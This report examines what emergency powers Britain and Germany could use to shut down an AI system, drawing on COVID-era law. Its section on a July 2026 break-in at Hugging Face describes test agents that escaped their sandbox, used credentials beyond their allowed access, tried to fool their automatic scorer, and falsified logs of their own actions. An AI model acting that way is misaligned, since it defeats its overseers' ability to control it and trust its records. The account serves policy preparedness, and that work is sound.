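# Legal emergency powers governments could use in a sudden AI crisis

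## Emergency powers and what it takes to stop an AI system

An emergency power is a legal power to respond to a serious and urgent threat faster or more broadly than normal law allows. Democracies keep such powers for wars, floods, riots and epidemics. They allow a government to close businesses, ban gatherings or order people to stay at home, often within a day and sometimes before parliament has voted. Bellenghi, of Maastricht University, says emergency law has two purposes, to grant these powers and to limit their use.

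Most of these laws are older than today's AI systems. If such a system began to do serious damage, for example by breaking into hospital networks, ministers would have to find a power in existing laws and then find somebody who could switch the system off.

### Three sources of emergency power

The most formal route is a state of emergency under the constitution. The government or the head of state declares an emergency, which activates exceptional powers, and in most countries parliament has a say in whether they continue. Spain's government, for example, can declare a "state of alarm" on its own for fifteen days but needs parliament's consent to extend it. Members of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, set out the principles behind such declarations in *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law* (Alivizatos, Bílková and colleagues,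 2020). Under these principles, a government should declare an emergency only if its normal powers are not enough to deal with the threat.

A parliament can also write an emergency regime into an ordinary statute, which sets out who may trigger it, for how long, and what ministers may then do. France's parliament did this in March 2020 when it created a "state of health emergency", modelled on the regime in force for two years after the 2015 terrorist attacks.

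The simplest source of emergency powers is a broad clause in an ordinary law, such as an epidemics act or a police act. Lawyers call this a general clause if it lets an authority take "necessary measures" against a danger without listing them. The authority can use it without declaring an emergency. A health officer who closes a restaurant over a salmonella outbreak relies on much the same kind of clause that several governments extended to whole populations in 2020.

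Most European states fought the pandemic with special statutes and ordinary law. According to Agence Europe, the Venice Commission counted 14 states in October 2020 that had declared an emergency and 14, including Britain, that had taken emergency measures without declaring one. Some of the declarations, including France's, rested on a statute, so only a minority of the states used their constitutions. *States of Emergencies* (Versteeg and Ginsburg, 2020) described a similar split worldwide in April 2020, between countries that declared constitutional emergencies and countries that relied on existing law.

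Governments had several reasons not to use constitutional emergency powers against the virus. Many constitutions reserve the state of emergency for war or revolt. Ireland's, for example, allows one only in time of war or armed rebellion, so it did not cover an epidemic. Emergency clauses also have a bad history in Europe, where Hitler used one in 1933 to suspend civil rights. Epidemic law was already strong, and Alivizatos and colleagues point out that a government has less need to declare an emergency when its ordinary powers to contain disease are extensive.

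Alivizatos and colleagues argue that formally declaring an emergency protects rights and legal certainty better than acting without a declaration, and they warn against blurring the line between ordinary and emergency law. They also found that many states passed new laws to deal with COVID-19, including states that already had wide emergency measures, so it seems that few found their existing law adequate.

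That is a discouraging precedent for AI, because epidemic law still needed fixing within weeks after more than a century of development, and the law on stopping AI is far less developed. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven.

### The legal terms

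However useful a measure is, it is unlawful without a legal basis, meaning a provision that authorises it. In March 2020, many governments in the European Union imposed their first Covid-19 restrictions with an unclear legal basis or none. Meyer-Resende reviewed all the member states and found that most had corrected this by the end of the month.

A measure must also be proportionate, meaning that it must suit its aim, go no further than needed and do no more harm than its benefits justify. A minister who closed a data centre to stop one customer's program would fail this test if the operator could have stopped it by suspending the customer's account.

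Anyone who wants to challenge an order quickly, or to force a government to issue one, can ask a court for interim relief, a fast and provisional decision before the full case. On 22 March 2020, in the first week of France's lockdown, the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, issued an order to the prime minister and the health minister about the extent of their measures. The applicants wanted stricter rules.

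A sunset clause ends a power or measure on a set date unless somebody renews it. Denmark's parliament put one in each of its 2020 amendments to the epidemics act.

Derogation is a state's formal notice under international law that it is suspending some of its human rights treaty duties during an emergency. The European Convention on Human Rights (Article 15) and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (Article 4) allow it only when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation. By Meyer-Resende's count, Estonia, Latvia and Romania were the only EU states to give such notice in the first months of the pandemic. An order to switch off a commercial AI service would probably not require derogation, since it mostly affects property and free expression, which the European Convention lets states restrict in normal times if they have good reason.

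### Who could receive a shutdown order

A shutdown order is any binding order to stop offering, running or using an AI system. Deciding who should receive the order is harder for AI than for a restaurant, because different companies may control different parts of the system. An AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Computers with specialised chips, usually in a data centre, load the file, and users send requests over the internet. When the model works as an agent, a program calls it repeatedly and lets it run code, browse the web and log in to other services. Perez found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 recorded cases of AI harm, and argues that a stop at one point may leave the activity running at another.

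The obvious party to order to stop an AI system is its provider, the company that develops and supplies it. The provider can close a single account or withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026 after an order from the United States government. Withdrawal ends all use through the provider's own service, in every country at once. It does not stop a stolen copy or remove what an agent has already left on other people's machines, such as a program that keeps running by itself. An order is also hard to enforce if the provider has no office or assets in the country that issues it.

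A cloud company or data centre operator can switch off its machines no matter whose model is on them, so it is the right recipient for an emergency order when a copy is running without the model provider's consent. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that an AI system running only in data centres would be fairly simple to shut down. Before that, however, somebody has to find out which machines it is on, for instance by tracing its internet address, and they warn that this could be very difficult or even impossible. Switching off the machines also cuts off other customers who use them, and it does not stop copies in other data centres.

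Internet service providers can block the addresses people use to reach a service. This stops most casual use within one country, but the model keeps running and users abroad are unaffected. Anyone in the country with a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country, can get around the block. Blocking also achieves little against an agent that attacks from a foreign server and keeps changing its address.

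The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, hospital or ministry. An order to a deployer does the least collateral damage because it ends one use and leaves the others alone. That also makes it nearly useless against a fault that appears at thousands of deployers at once. The EU's AI Act already requires systems it classes as high-risk to have a stop button or a similar procedure, and requires deployers to suspend use when they have reason to think the system presents a risk. Perez objects that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when the system may start again.

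The remaining option is to have the electricity supplier cut power to the data centre. This works even if the operator refuses to cooperate, once the batteries and backup generators have run down. Cutting power to a whole district also cuts off the homes and clinics there. Barnett and colleagues mention shutting down parts of the grid, alongside electromagnetic pulse weapons, as a possible last resort against an AI system that has spread across personal computers, but they are unsure whether stopping such a system is technically feasible. A court seems unlikely to find either measure proportionate in anything short of a catastrophe.

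Nearly all of these orders depend on a few companies controlling every copy of the model, which is not the case for open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these model files, so the developer cannot withdraw them, and each person who has the files can act as provider, host and deployer at once. An order to the developer stops official downloads, and a network block slows new downloads, but neither removes copies that people already have. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) notes that other people can also modify an open model with little oversight, which makes early warning signs harder to catch. Orders to data centres still have some effect, because the largest open models need far more computing power than a home computer has. A small model on a laptop can keep running on battery for a few hours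 after the power is cut.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had intended or noticed the break-in. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems and had lowered their safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but it did have a channel for installing software packages. The agents got out by exploiting a flaw in that channel that the software's maker did not know about.

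The main part of the attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, over a weekend, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later identified 1,200 agents that had turned a file-sharing system into a message board, and 700 that joined the attack. One agent found Hugging Face credentials and designed a malicious dataset that made the company's servers share unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of other agents were using the same method. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers to their test and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts had described them as stealing the answers.

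The intrusion at Hugging Face involved tens of thousands of automated actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments, directed through channels that kept moving between public services. The company's AI-assisted alarm system flagged the intrusion, and staff closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists fairly modest damage: unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering with public models.

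The staff did all this without knowing whose agents they were fighting. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it knew an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model powered it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and the next day it found evidence that its own agents were responsible. That day it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials its investigation had turned up, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

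Even with every imaginable power, a minister on Sunday 12 July would not have known which provider to name in an order. An order to a host was possible in principle, since the agents had set up a launch base on the cloud platform Modal, where a customer had left an entry point unsecured (Fortune, 2026). Closing it would have removed one base, but the models would have kept running in OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI later counted four accounts on four outside services that its models had got into during the incident. A power over products on the market would not have covered the prototype that led the attack, because it was not for sale.

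The minister would also have needed a reason to act that weekend. In 2025 Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. The evidence can also be unreliable. The July agents ran a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions, so a government that relied on those logs could have defended its order in court with falsified evidence.

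Open-weight models are hard to shut down by legal order, but one helped the victim of this attack, Hugging Face, investigate it. Staff first tried commercial models, but the safety filters blocked their requests because they contained real attack code. They then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. At the time, they could not rule out that the attacker was also using an open-weight model. If a government had responded to that suspicion by banning the running of open models, the defenders would have lost the tool they were using.

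## Britain: lockdown under public health law

Britain has no single written constitution and no constitutional state of emergency, so ministers usually get emergency powers from an Act of Parliament. In March 2020 they could have used either the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which covers infection and contamination, or the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which covers almost every kind of emergency. They locked down England under the 1984 Act and avoided using the 2004 Act throughout the pandemic. In an AI crisis, they would probably have to use the 2004 Act.

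### From announcement to law

The Court of Appeal judgment in *R (Dolan and others) v SSHSC and another* (Burnett, King and Singh, 2020) sets out how the lockdown became law. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced it on 23 March 2020, and the health secretary made the regulations at 1 p.m. on 26 March. Until then, the instruction to stay at home had no legal force, although separate regulations had closed some businesses from 21 March. Schools closed to most pupils at the government's request, without a legal order.

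The regulations closed most shops, pubs and places of worship, banned public gatherings of more than two people and made it a crime to leave home without a reasonable excuse. They were due to expire after six months. Until then the health secretary had to review them every 21 days and end any restriction that was no longer necessary. But new regulations kept replacing old ones. Johnson had said on 19 March that the country could "turn the tide" within twelve weeks. The last legal restrictions in England ended 101 weeks after that remark, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), a report for the public inquiry into the pandemic.

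The lockdown's legal basis was section 45C of the 1984 Act, a general clause that Parliament added in 2008 after the SARS outbreak. It lets ministers make regulations to prevent or control the spread of infection, including restrictions on "persons, things or premises". Ministers must judge each restriction to be proportionate, and they cannot directly impose medical examinations, quarantine or detention in hospital.

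Both Houses of Parliament normally have to approve a draft of such regulations before the minister signs them. Under the urgent procedure in section 45R, the minister declares that there is no time for this and signs first. The regulations then lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them, and if either House votes against them, they end that day. Any period when both Houses are away for more than four days doesn't count towards the 28 days, so approval can lawfully come later than four weeks. The minister can also make new regulations after the old ones lapse. Parliament approved the first lockdown some weeks after it had taken effect.

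The Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard, 2020-2022* (2020) lists 582 coronavirus-related statutory instruments, the usual form of ministerial regulations, up to March 2022. Of these, 118 needed Parliament's approval only after ministers had signed them, including 100 made under the urgent power in the 1984 Act. Another 417 needed no vote unless a member of either House moved to annul them, and only 44 needed approval in advance. In 66 cases the rules took effect before Parliament had received the text. Ministers sometimes changed the rules very quickly. In September 2020 they amended the area covered by the rules for Blackburn and Bradford twice in twelve hours.

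The House of Lords Constitution Committee describes weaker parliamentary scrutiny in *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021), saying that the "vast majority" of the regulations became law before either House had seen them. The two accounts seem to differ because they count different things. Ministers had signed 537 of the 582 instruments before Parliament received them, but most of those 537 took effect only afterwards, so members had at least a little time to read them first.

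### The Dolan case

Simon Dolan, a businessman, challenged the lockdown with an employee of one of his companies and a school pupil. In July 2020, the High Court refused them permission to bring the case. The Court of Appeal let them argue only that the health secretary had no legal power to make the regulations, and on 1 December it ruled that he did.

Under the 1984 Act, a magistrate can order an infected person, or a group of people, to stay away from others. Dolan's lawyers argued that the health secretary could likewise impose such restrictions only on individuals and groups, and so could not confine a whole population. They also relied on the principle that Parliament must use clear words to override fundamental rights, and pointed out that the government could have used the 2004 Act.

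Burnett and the other judges held that the opening words of section 45C "could not be broader". They found that Parliament had rewritten the public health Act in 2008 so that ministers could respond to a widespread epidemic, and that ministers could not do so if they could only restrict people one group at a time. The judges accepted that the health secretary might also have been able to use the 2004 Act, but a minister who has two lawful powers may choose between them.

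Dolan also argued that the lockdown was irrational and breached human rights. The government had replaced the regulations in July, so these complaints were academic by the time of the appeal. The judges still considered most of them and found them not arguable. They held, for example, that it was a political judgement whether to ease restrictions in April because hospitals had 3,000 spare beds. They gave weight to the expert advice the health secretary had taken and to Parliament's approval, which came late.

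A government defending an AI shutdown order could expect some of the same deference, since it too would be acting on expert advice about a danger nobody fully understood. Its legal basis would be harder to defend. The health secretary won that point because Parliament had designed the power for epidemics, and Britain has no comparable statute for AI. The government would also have less time to prepare. Dolan brought his claim almost two months after the regulations were made, a delay the judges thought was probably too long. An AI company losing its whole British business would probably ask for interim relief within hours.

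The 1984 Act covers only infection or contamination that could significantly harm human health, so it does not cover computer viruses. A minister might conceivably invoke it against a model that was helping someone spread a pathogen, by arguing that a server is a "thing" and a data centre is "premises". That reading would be novel, and the Dolan judgment does not settle whether it is correct.

### Why ministers left the Civil Contingencies Act unused

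The 2004 Act would have given Parliament much more control. Both Houses would have had to approve the lockdown regulations within seven days of receiving them, and ministers would have had to remake them every 30 days. The Houses could also have amended the regulations, whereas under the 1984 Act they could only accept or reject them.

Lord Bethell, a junior health minister, told the Lords in March 2021 that using the 2004 Act "was never possible", because it is a last resort with very strict conditions. Michael Gove, then Cabinet Office minister, said it was designed for a "bolt from the blue" and that the pandemic had been a developing threat. Bethell also told the Constitution Committee that a legal challenge to the government's use of the Act would have had a good chance of succeeding, because the government had known the virus was coming.

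Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, told the committee that neither the wording of the Act nor the official guidance supported this explanation. She seems to be right about the wording, since the Act requires an emergency to be urgent but not unexpected.

The last-resort argument is stronger. Ministers can make emergency regulations only if they are necessary, which is hard to show if another law would do. Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, told a parliamentary committee that the Act is usable only if no other statutory power exists. The Act's wording is somewhat looser, because regulations also count as necessary if the other law might not be effective enough. Without hearing detailed argument, the Court of Appeal thought the Act would have covered the pandemic. Ministers had reason to be cautious, but Bethell was wrong to suggest that the law clearly left them no choice.

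Sumption and Baroness Hale, a former president of the Supreme Court, both said that the scrutiny required by the 2004 Act was more appropriate, whichever law ministers used. The House of Lords Constitution Committee agreed but warned that the Act was not a complete solution. It gives ministers even broader powers than the 1984 Act, and Parliament might have had to consider large batches of regulations every month. The committee thought ministers could at least have used it temporarily while Parliament passed a proper law. Another parliamentary committee also suggested using it as a "stop-gap".

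Both Houses of Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in three sitting days. Officials had based it on draft legislation prepared after a 2016 flu exercise, and Parliament had not been consulted on that draft. The Act contained no lockdown power for England, even though Johnson announced the lockdown while Parliament was considering the bill.

Both of the ministers' objections would be weaker in an AI crisis. An attack by AI agents could easily come without warning, and there is no AI equivalent of the 1984 Act for ministers to use first.

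### Part 2 of the Act, step by step

The emergency powers are in Part 2 of the 2004 Act. In section 19 the UK Parliament defined an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom or one of its regions, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. A threat to human welfare counts only if it involves, causes or may cause something on a fixed list:

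- deaths, injuries or illness
- people losing their homes
- property damage
- disruption of health services or transport
- disruption of communications
- disruption of supplies of food, water, fuel, energy or money

Section 21 sets three conditions. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it, and the need for them must be urgent. When another law might do the same job, the regulations still count as necessary if using that law would risk serious delay, or if ministers cannot find out in time whether it covers the case. The second provision would help a minister whose lawyers still disagreed about which AI power applied.

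The monarch normally makes the regulations by Order in Council, a formal order issued on ministers' advice. If arranging one would cause serious delay, the prime minister or any secretary of state can make the regulations alone. They must begin with a statement describing the emergency and declaring that the regulations are appropriate, proportionate and compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The minister should consult the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish authorities if the regulations affect them, but can skip this if there is no time.

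Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. Ministers can ban activities, suspend other laws, and confiscate or destroy property with or without compensation. They can also authorise officials to give spoken orders.

Ministers cannot use the regulations to conscript people, ban strikes, alter criminal procedure or amend the Human Rights Act. The maximum penalty for breaking the regulations is three months in prison or a fine at the top of the standard scale for minor offences. Courts can strike the regulations down for breaching human rights, even where they amend an Act of Parliament. The regulations must also require a minister to appoint an emergency coordinator for each nation or English region they cover, though this seems less useful in a software crisis than in a flood.

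The minister must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. If either House is on a long break, its Speaker must recall it to meet within five days of the signing. The regulations lapse seven days after Parliament receives them unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse 30 days after signing, though ministers can make new ones. If a minister had signed regulations on Sunday 12 July 2026, during the attack on Hugging Face, and presented them on the Monday, both Houses would have had to approve them by the end of 19 July. The regulations would have expired at the end of 10 August.

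### Would the Act cover an AI crisis?

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 would cover an AI crisis that did serious damage of a familiar kind. If AI agents locked hospitals out of their records or shut down a water company's pumps, ministers could cite the disruption of health services or the water supply as grounds for using emergency powers, even though the cause was software. The Act also covers disruption of a "system of communication". It does not define that term, but the ordinary meaning includes the phone network and presumably the internet. The word "disruption" is harder to apply, because an agent that quietly read everybody's messages while the network ran normally would not obviously be disrupting it.

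Some serious AI incidents would fall outside the legal definition of an emergency. The Hugging Face break-in did not come close to threatening serious damage to human welfare in Britain. The list of harms that count does not include a flood of faked videos before an election. Harm to a bank or a public body does not by itself create an emergency, although ministers can make regulations to protect banks and public functions once there is one. If an AI agent corrupted the tax records, ministers would have to argue that it was interrupting the supply of money or damaging property, and it is debatable whether data counts as property here. A secretary of state can add the disruption of other services to the list, but only after both Houses have approved a draft order, which would probably take too long in a sudden crisis.

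The terrorism route also looks narrow, because British law defines terrorism partly by its political, religious, racial or ideological purpose. That definition might cover people who used an AI system for such a purpose, but it would not easily cover AI agents trying to cheat on a test.

A minister could act before any harm has begun if an emergency is "about to occur" and the situation "may cause" one of the listed harms. This would cover a model that had got into the control systems of the electricity grid but had not yet interfered with them. A warning that a new model might be able to do this next year would not be enough. Cases in between are harder. If a model had copied itself onto unknown servers and done nothing since, the minister would need evidence of what it was likely to do.

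Ministers could use the regulations to order a data centre operator in Britain to suspend a customer, preserve its records or switch off machines. The regulations could also let an official give these orders by phone. Their effect would have to be proportionate to the emergency, and someone would have to draft them very quickly. Before the Second World War, British departments had a "War Book" with step-by-step instructions for the transition to war. Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* says that this practice ended in 2004 and that Part 2 is widely regarded as inadequate for war.

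A foreign provider is harder to control. The emergency may start abroad, as long as it threatens serious damage in the United Kingdom, but the regulations must specify the parts of the United Kingdom in which they apply. They could forbid an American company to serve users in Britain and could bind its British staff and servers. In practice, they could not make it switch off a computer in Texas, and a magistrates' court fine would hardly deter it. Ministers would do better to order British internet providers to block the service and British data centres to suspend the company's accounts, though neither order would do much to stop an agent attacking from abroad.

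### Other British powers

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The MP Alex Sobel, who has proposed an amendment to let ministers shut down data centres, made a similar complaint in June 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). The criticism seems too strong for a crisis that meets the definition in Part 2. It is much closer to the truth for anything smaller or earlier, where ministers have only narrower powers that Parliament wrote for other purposes.

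The Communications Act 2003 may be the most useful of these. A secretary of state can direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide electronic communications networks or services if this is necessary for public safety, public health or national security. Ministers could use this power against a network operator whose systems were carrying an attack, but they would struggle to use it against a chatbot, which supplies content over a network and is probably not a communications service under the Act.

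The National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies only when somebody gains control of a company or of certain assets, including software. It lets ministers freeze a deal while they examine it, and block or unwind it if it endangers national security. Ministers could therefore stop a hostile buyer from acquiring a British AI laboratory or its model weights, but they could not use the Act if a model became dangerous without a change of control.

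Export controls have a similar gap. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, by NEPIC, an industry group in north-east England, points out that the Export Control Act 2002 does not mention AI but covers software and technology with both civilian and military uses, which could include AI. The government could use the Act to stop a British company from exporting a model, but not to stop a foreign model from doing damage in Britain. The second problem is more likely because American companies dominate the industry.

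Regulators have some powers of their own. The data protection regulator can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully, with 24 hours' notice in urgent cases. Such an order could take a chatbot offline if it was leaking medical records, but it would not cover an agent that attacked a power station without using personal data. Under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, regulators can make operators of essential services and cloud companies fix weaknesses in their security. This is useful for dealing with the victims of an attack, or with a cloud company whose poor security let the attacker in, but it is not a general power to switch off a customer's model. According to POST, Parliament's science office, a bill now before Parliament would reform these regulations.

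Part 1 of the Civil Contingencies Act also says that, if there is no time for a formal order, a minister can direct councils, police forces, fire services or health bodies in writing to use their existing powers. The direction lasts up to 21 days. A minister could tell a chief constable to act against a data centre, but could not give the police a new power to shut it down. Once both Houses have approved a draft order, ministers can add other organisations, including data centre operators, to the list of bodies they can direct.

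Ministers can also ask for voluntary action. Schools closed in March 2020 at the government's request, and an AI company might well withdraw a model after a phone call from the prime minister, particularly if the damage was already public. This could be Britain's fastest option when the provider is in another country. But the company has to know that its model is causing the damage, and OpenAI did not know this during the July attack.

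## Germany: the 2021 federal lockdown law

Germany entered the pandemic with a general clause much like the one British ministers used. Over the next thirteen months its parliament, the Bundestag, added a list of permitted measures and then a statute that imposed restrictions automatically once infections passed a fixed number. These were all ordinary laws, and the federal government never invoked the emergency articles of the constitution, the Basic Law.

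### State rules under a general clause

Section 28 of the Infection Protection Act requires the authorities to take the "necessary protective measures" for as long as needed to stop a disease from spreading. Section 32 lets the sixteen state governments do the same by ordinance, which means binding rules that ministers make without a vote in parliament. Most German restrictions in the spring of 2020 were based on these two sections, so the rules differed from state to state. An ordinance in Saxony, for example, limited whom people could be with in public, according to Landesanwaltschaft Bayern (2023), the office that represents Bavaria in court.

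The clause did not fit a lockdown well at first, because it let officials make people stay where they were only until other protective measures were in place. That suited a plane full of exposed passengers better than a whole population. Parliament widened this power in a law dated 27 March 2020, a week after Bavaria had told its residents to stay at home.

Bavaria had also used a doubtful legal form, a general order, which is an administrative decision addressed to a group of people. A court questioned whether it should have made an ordinance instead. UK Human Rights Blog's *Covid-19 Movement restrictions* (2020) reports that the two people who sued won, but everyone else in Bavaria still had to obey the order. Three days later, Bavaria's constitutional court rejected a challenge to an ordinance that imposed similar restrictions.

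Critics also objected that parliament had decided too little. Under a long-standing doctrine of German constitutional law, the legislature must decide all essential matters itself, especially how far the state may restrict fundamental rights, and may leave only the details to ministers. Article 80 of the Basic Law also requires a statute authorising ordinances to set out the content, purpose and extent of the power. A clause that allows whatever is "necessary" specifies little of this. Defenders usually argue that no legislature can list in advance what a new danger will require, so the authorities may rely on a general clause until parliament has had time to write a better one.

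The doctrine leaves room for changing technology. In its 1978 decision on the Kalkar nuclear reactor, the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament itself had to decide whether to allow nuclear power. The court also held that parliament could require safety to keep up with the state of science and leave regulators to apply that standard. A German law on stopping AI systems could presumably follow the same pattern.

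As the restrictions continued, some judges became less willing to accept the general clause as a legal basis for them. One court held that the longer the measures lasted, the stronger the case for a specific federal statute, according to a summary reprinted by the legal publisher Alpmann Schmidt. It added that even a steep rise in infections did not excuse an authority from considering alternatives. In October 2020, courts in Baden-Württemberg and Lower Saxony struck down bans on hotel stays by travellers from badly affected areas. The Baden-Württemberg authorities had not shown that hotels were spreading the virus, according to Medical Xpress (2020).

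The Bundestag responded in November 2020 with section 28a, which listed seventeen kinds of measure, from mask rules to closing shops. States could confine people to their homes only if other measures would leave a serious risk of failing to contain the virus. Their ordinances now had to include reasons and normally expired after four weeks. The section also set infection thresholds, which the law professor Ferdinand Wollenschlaeger explained to a Bundestag committee. At 35 new infections per 100,000 people in a week, states were to consider broad measures, and at 50, comprehensive ones. Even after infections passed a threshold, a state government had to order each measure separately.

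### How the emergency brake worked

This left too much to the states. The chancellor and the state premiers kept agreeing on common rules, which the states then applied differently. In its draft of a new law, the federal health ministry argued that the measures states took at an infection rate of 50 had not stopped the rate from reaching 100. On 22 April 2021 the new law added section 28b, the "federal emergency brake", to the Infection Protection Act. It took effect the next day.

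The brake applied district by district. If the weekly rate was above 100 per 100,000 on three consecutive days, the restrictions began two days after the third. The figures came from the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, which published them daily. In a district of 200,000 people, a rate of 100 means 200 new infections in seven days, so the brake could have started like this:

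| Day | New infections in the past seven days | Rate per 100,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 196 | 98 | Below the threshold |
| Tuesday | 204 | 102 | First day above it |
| Wednesday | 212 | 106 | Second day |
| Thursday | 220 | 110 | Third day |
| Friday | 226 | 113 | No restrictions yet |
| Saturday | 230 | 115 | Restrictions begin |

From Saturday, a household could meet only one other person, restaurants and leisure facilities had to close, and people had to stay at home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. unless they had a reason listed in the statute, such as work or a medical emergency. The statute imposed these rules automatically, and the local authority only announced the date they took effect.

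The restrictions ended two days after the rate had been below 100 for five working days in a row. German law counts Saturday as a working day, and Sundays did not break the sequence. If the rate in this district had dropped to 95 on the Monday and stayed there, the restrictions would have ended on the following Sunday, after eight days. If it had risen to 101 on the Thursday, the count would have restarted on Friday and the restrictions would have lasted until the end of the next Thursday.

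The law imposed further restrictions at higher infection rates. Above 150, or 300 infections in this district, shops could no longer admit customers by appointment, although food shops, pharmacies and some others stayed open. Above 165, or 330 infections, most schools had to stop teaching in person. *Antrag auf abstrakte Normenkontrolle beim Bundesverfassungsgericht* (Brandner, Jacobi and colleagues, 2021), a motion challenging the law, reproduces its full text.

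Regardless of the infection rate, the brake could apply only while the Bundestag's declaration of a national epidemic was in force, and no later than 30 June 2021. States could still impose stricter rules. The federal government could relax the brake's rules by ordinance with parliament's consent, and on 8 May it did so for people who had recovered or were fully vaccinated.

### The Constitutional Court's decisions

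Within two weeks of the brake taking effect, the Federal Constitutional Court refused to suspend the curfew temporarily. The court explained in *Applications for a preliminary injunction against night curfews* (2021) that its refusal did not settle whether the curfew was constitutional. It ruled on that question in November, almost five months after the law expired.

In its main decision on the law, *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court unanimously upheld the curfew and the limits on meeting people. The eight judges applied the ordinary proportionality test rather than a looser standard for emergencies, but they gave parliament broad discretion to judge uncertain facts.

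The court checks parliament's view of the facts more or less closely depending on the subject, the rights at stake and how much parliament could have known. When a law restricts rights severely, parliament may not simply resolve every doubt against the people it restricts. But if the law protects something as important as life and the science is still unsettled, parliament needs only a "tenable" assessment of the available evidence.

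The evidence for limiting contacts was strong. On the day of the law, 5,049 Covid patients were in intensive care and only 6.9% of the population had received two vaccine doses. The scientific and medical bodies that answered the court's questions agreed that fewer contacts meant fewer infections. The evidence for the curfew was weaker, because nobody could fully separate its effect from that of the other measures. The judges accepted the curfew anyway, since parliament could reasonably assume that people kept to the contact limits less strictly in private homes at night.

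The judges assessed parliament's forecast by what parliament knew in April 2021, so later proof that the curfew had failed would not have made it unlawful from the start. The longer a measure lasts, the less parliament may rely on its original forecast if it could have found out more. They also said that extensive curfews are acceptable only in "situations involving extreme danger".

In a companion decision, the court upheld the school closures but recognised for the first time that children have a right to schooling that they can assert against the state (court announcement, reprinted in LabourNet 2021).

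The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group that had supported one of the complaints, noted that the court stressed parliament's wide latitude at almost every step. The law professor Brenner was more sympathetic and told Handelsblatt (2022) that the judges could only make a rough assessment because they had no way of knowing whether the measures worked.

Brandner and the other members of the far-right AfD who had signed the motion separately disputed the automatic design. They argued that the infection rate was too weak an indicator to justify each restriction in each place. They also said that citizens could now turn only to the Constitutional Court, because there was no official's order to challenge in other courts, and that emergency rules this severe belonged in the Basic Law itself. The Constitutional Court rejected the argument about access to justice, because people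 could still ask an administrative court to declare that a restriction did not apply to them. It also accepted the infection rate as a trigger, because the rate gave the earliest warning of pressure on hospitals and anyone could look it up.

The court based this leeway on parliament's democratic mandate, so an agency that shut down an AI model on thin evidence could probably not claim as much. The judges also approved the brake as a general rule that covered practically everyone in Germany. A statute aimed at one person faces a stricter test and needs a compelling reason, and the same would probably apply to a law that switched off one named company's model.

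### The ruling against Bavaria

On 22 November 2022 the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for disputes with the authorities, ruled on the first lockdown. It upheld Saxony's contact limits and closures but found Bavaria's stay-at-home rule unlawful. Verfassungsblog's *Einmal Top, einmal Flop* (2022) summed up the two judgments as allowing a great deal, but not everything, at the start of a pandemic.

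The general clause survived. The Bayerische Staatsregierung, Bavaria's government, pointed out that the court had accepted measures covering the whole population and had found no breach of parliament's right to decide essential matters. A Bavarian court had also found the clause specific enough in October 2021, according to Gesetze Bayern (2021), the state's legal database.

Bavaria lost because its exceptions were too narrow. People could leave home only for a good reason, and spending time outdoors did not count as one, even alone or with their own household. Reading on an empty park bench was therefore illegal. In June 2023 the same court reached a similar result on Saxony's ban on assemblies in *Untersagung von Versammlungen anlässlich der Corona-Pandemie* (2023), ruling that the clause was a valid legal basis but the ban was disproportionate.

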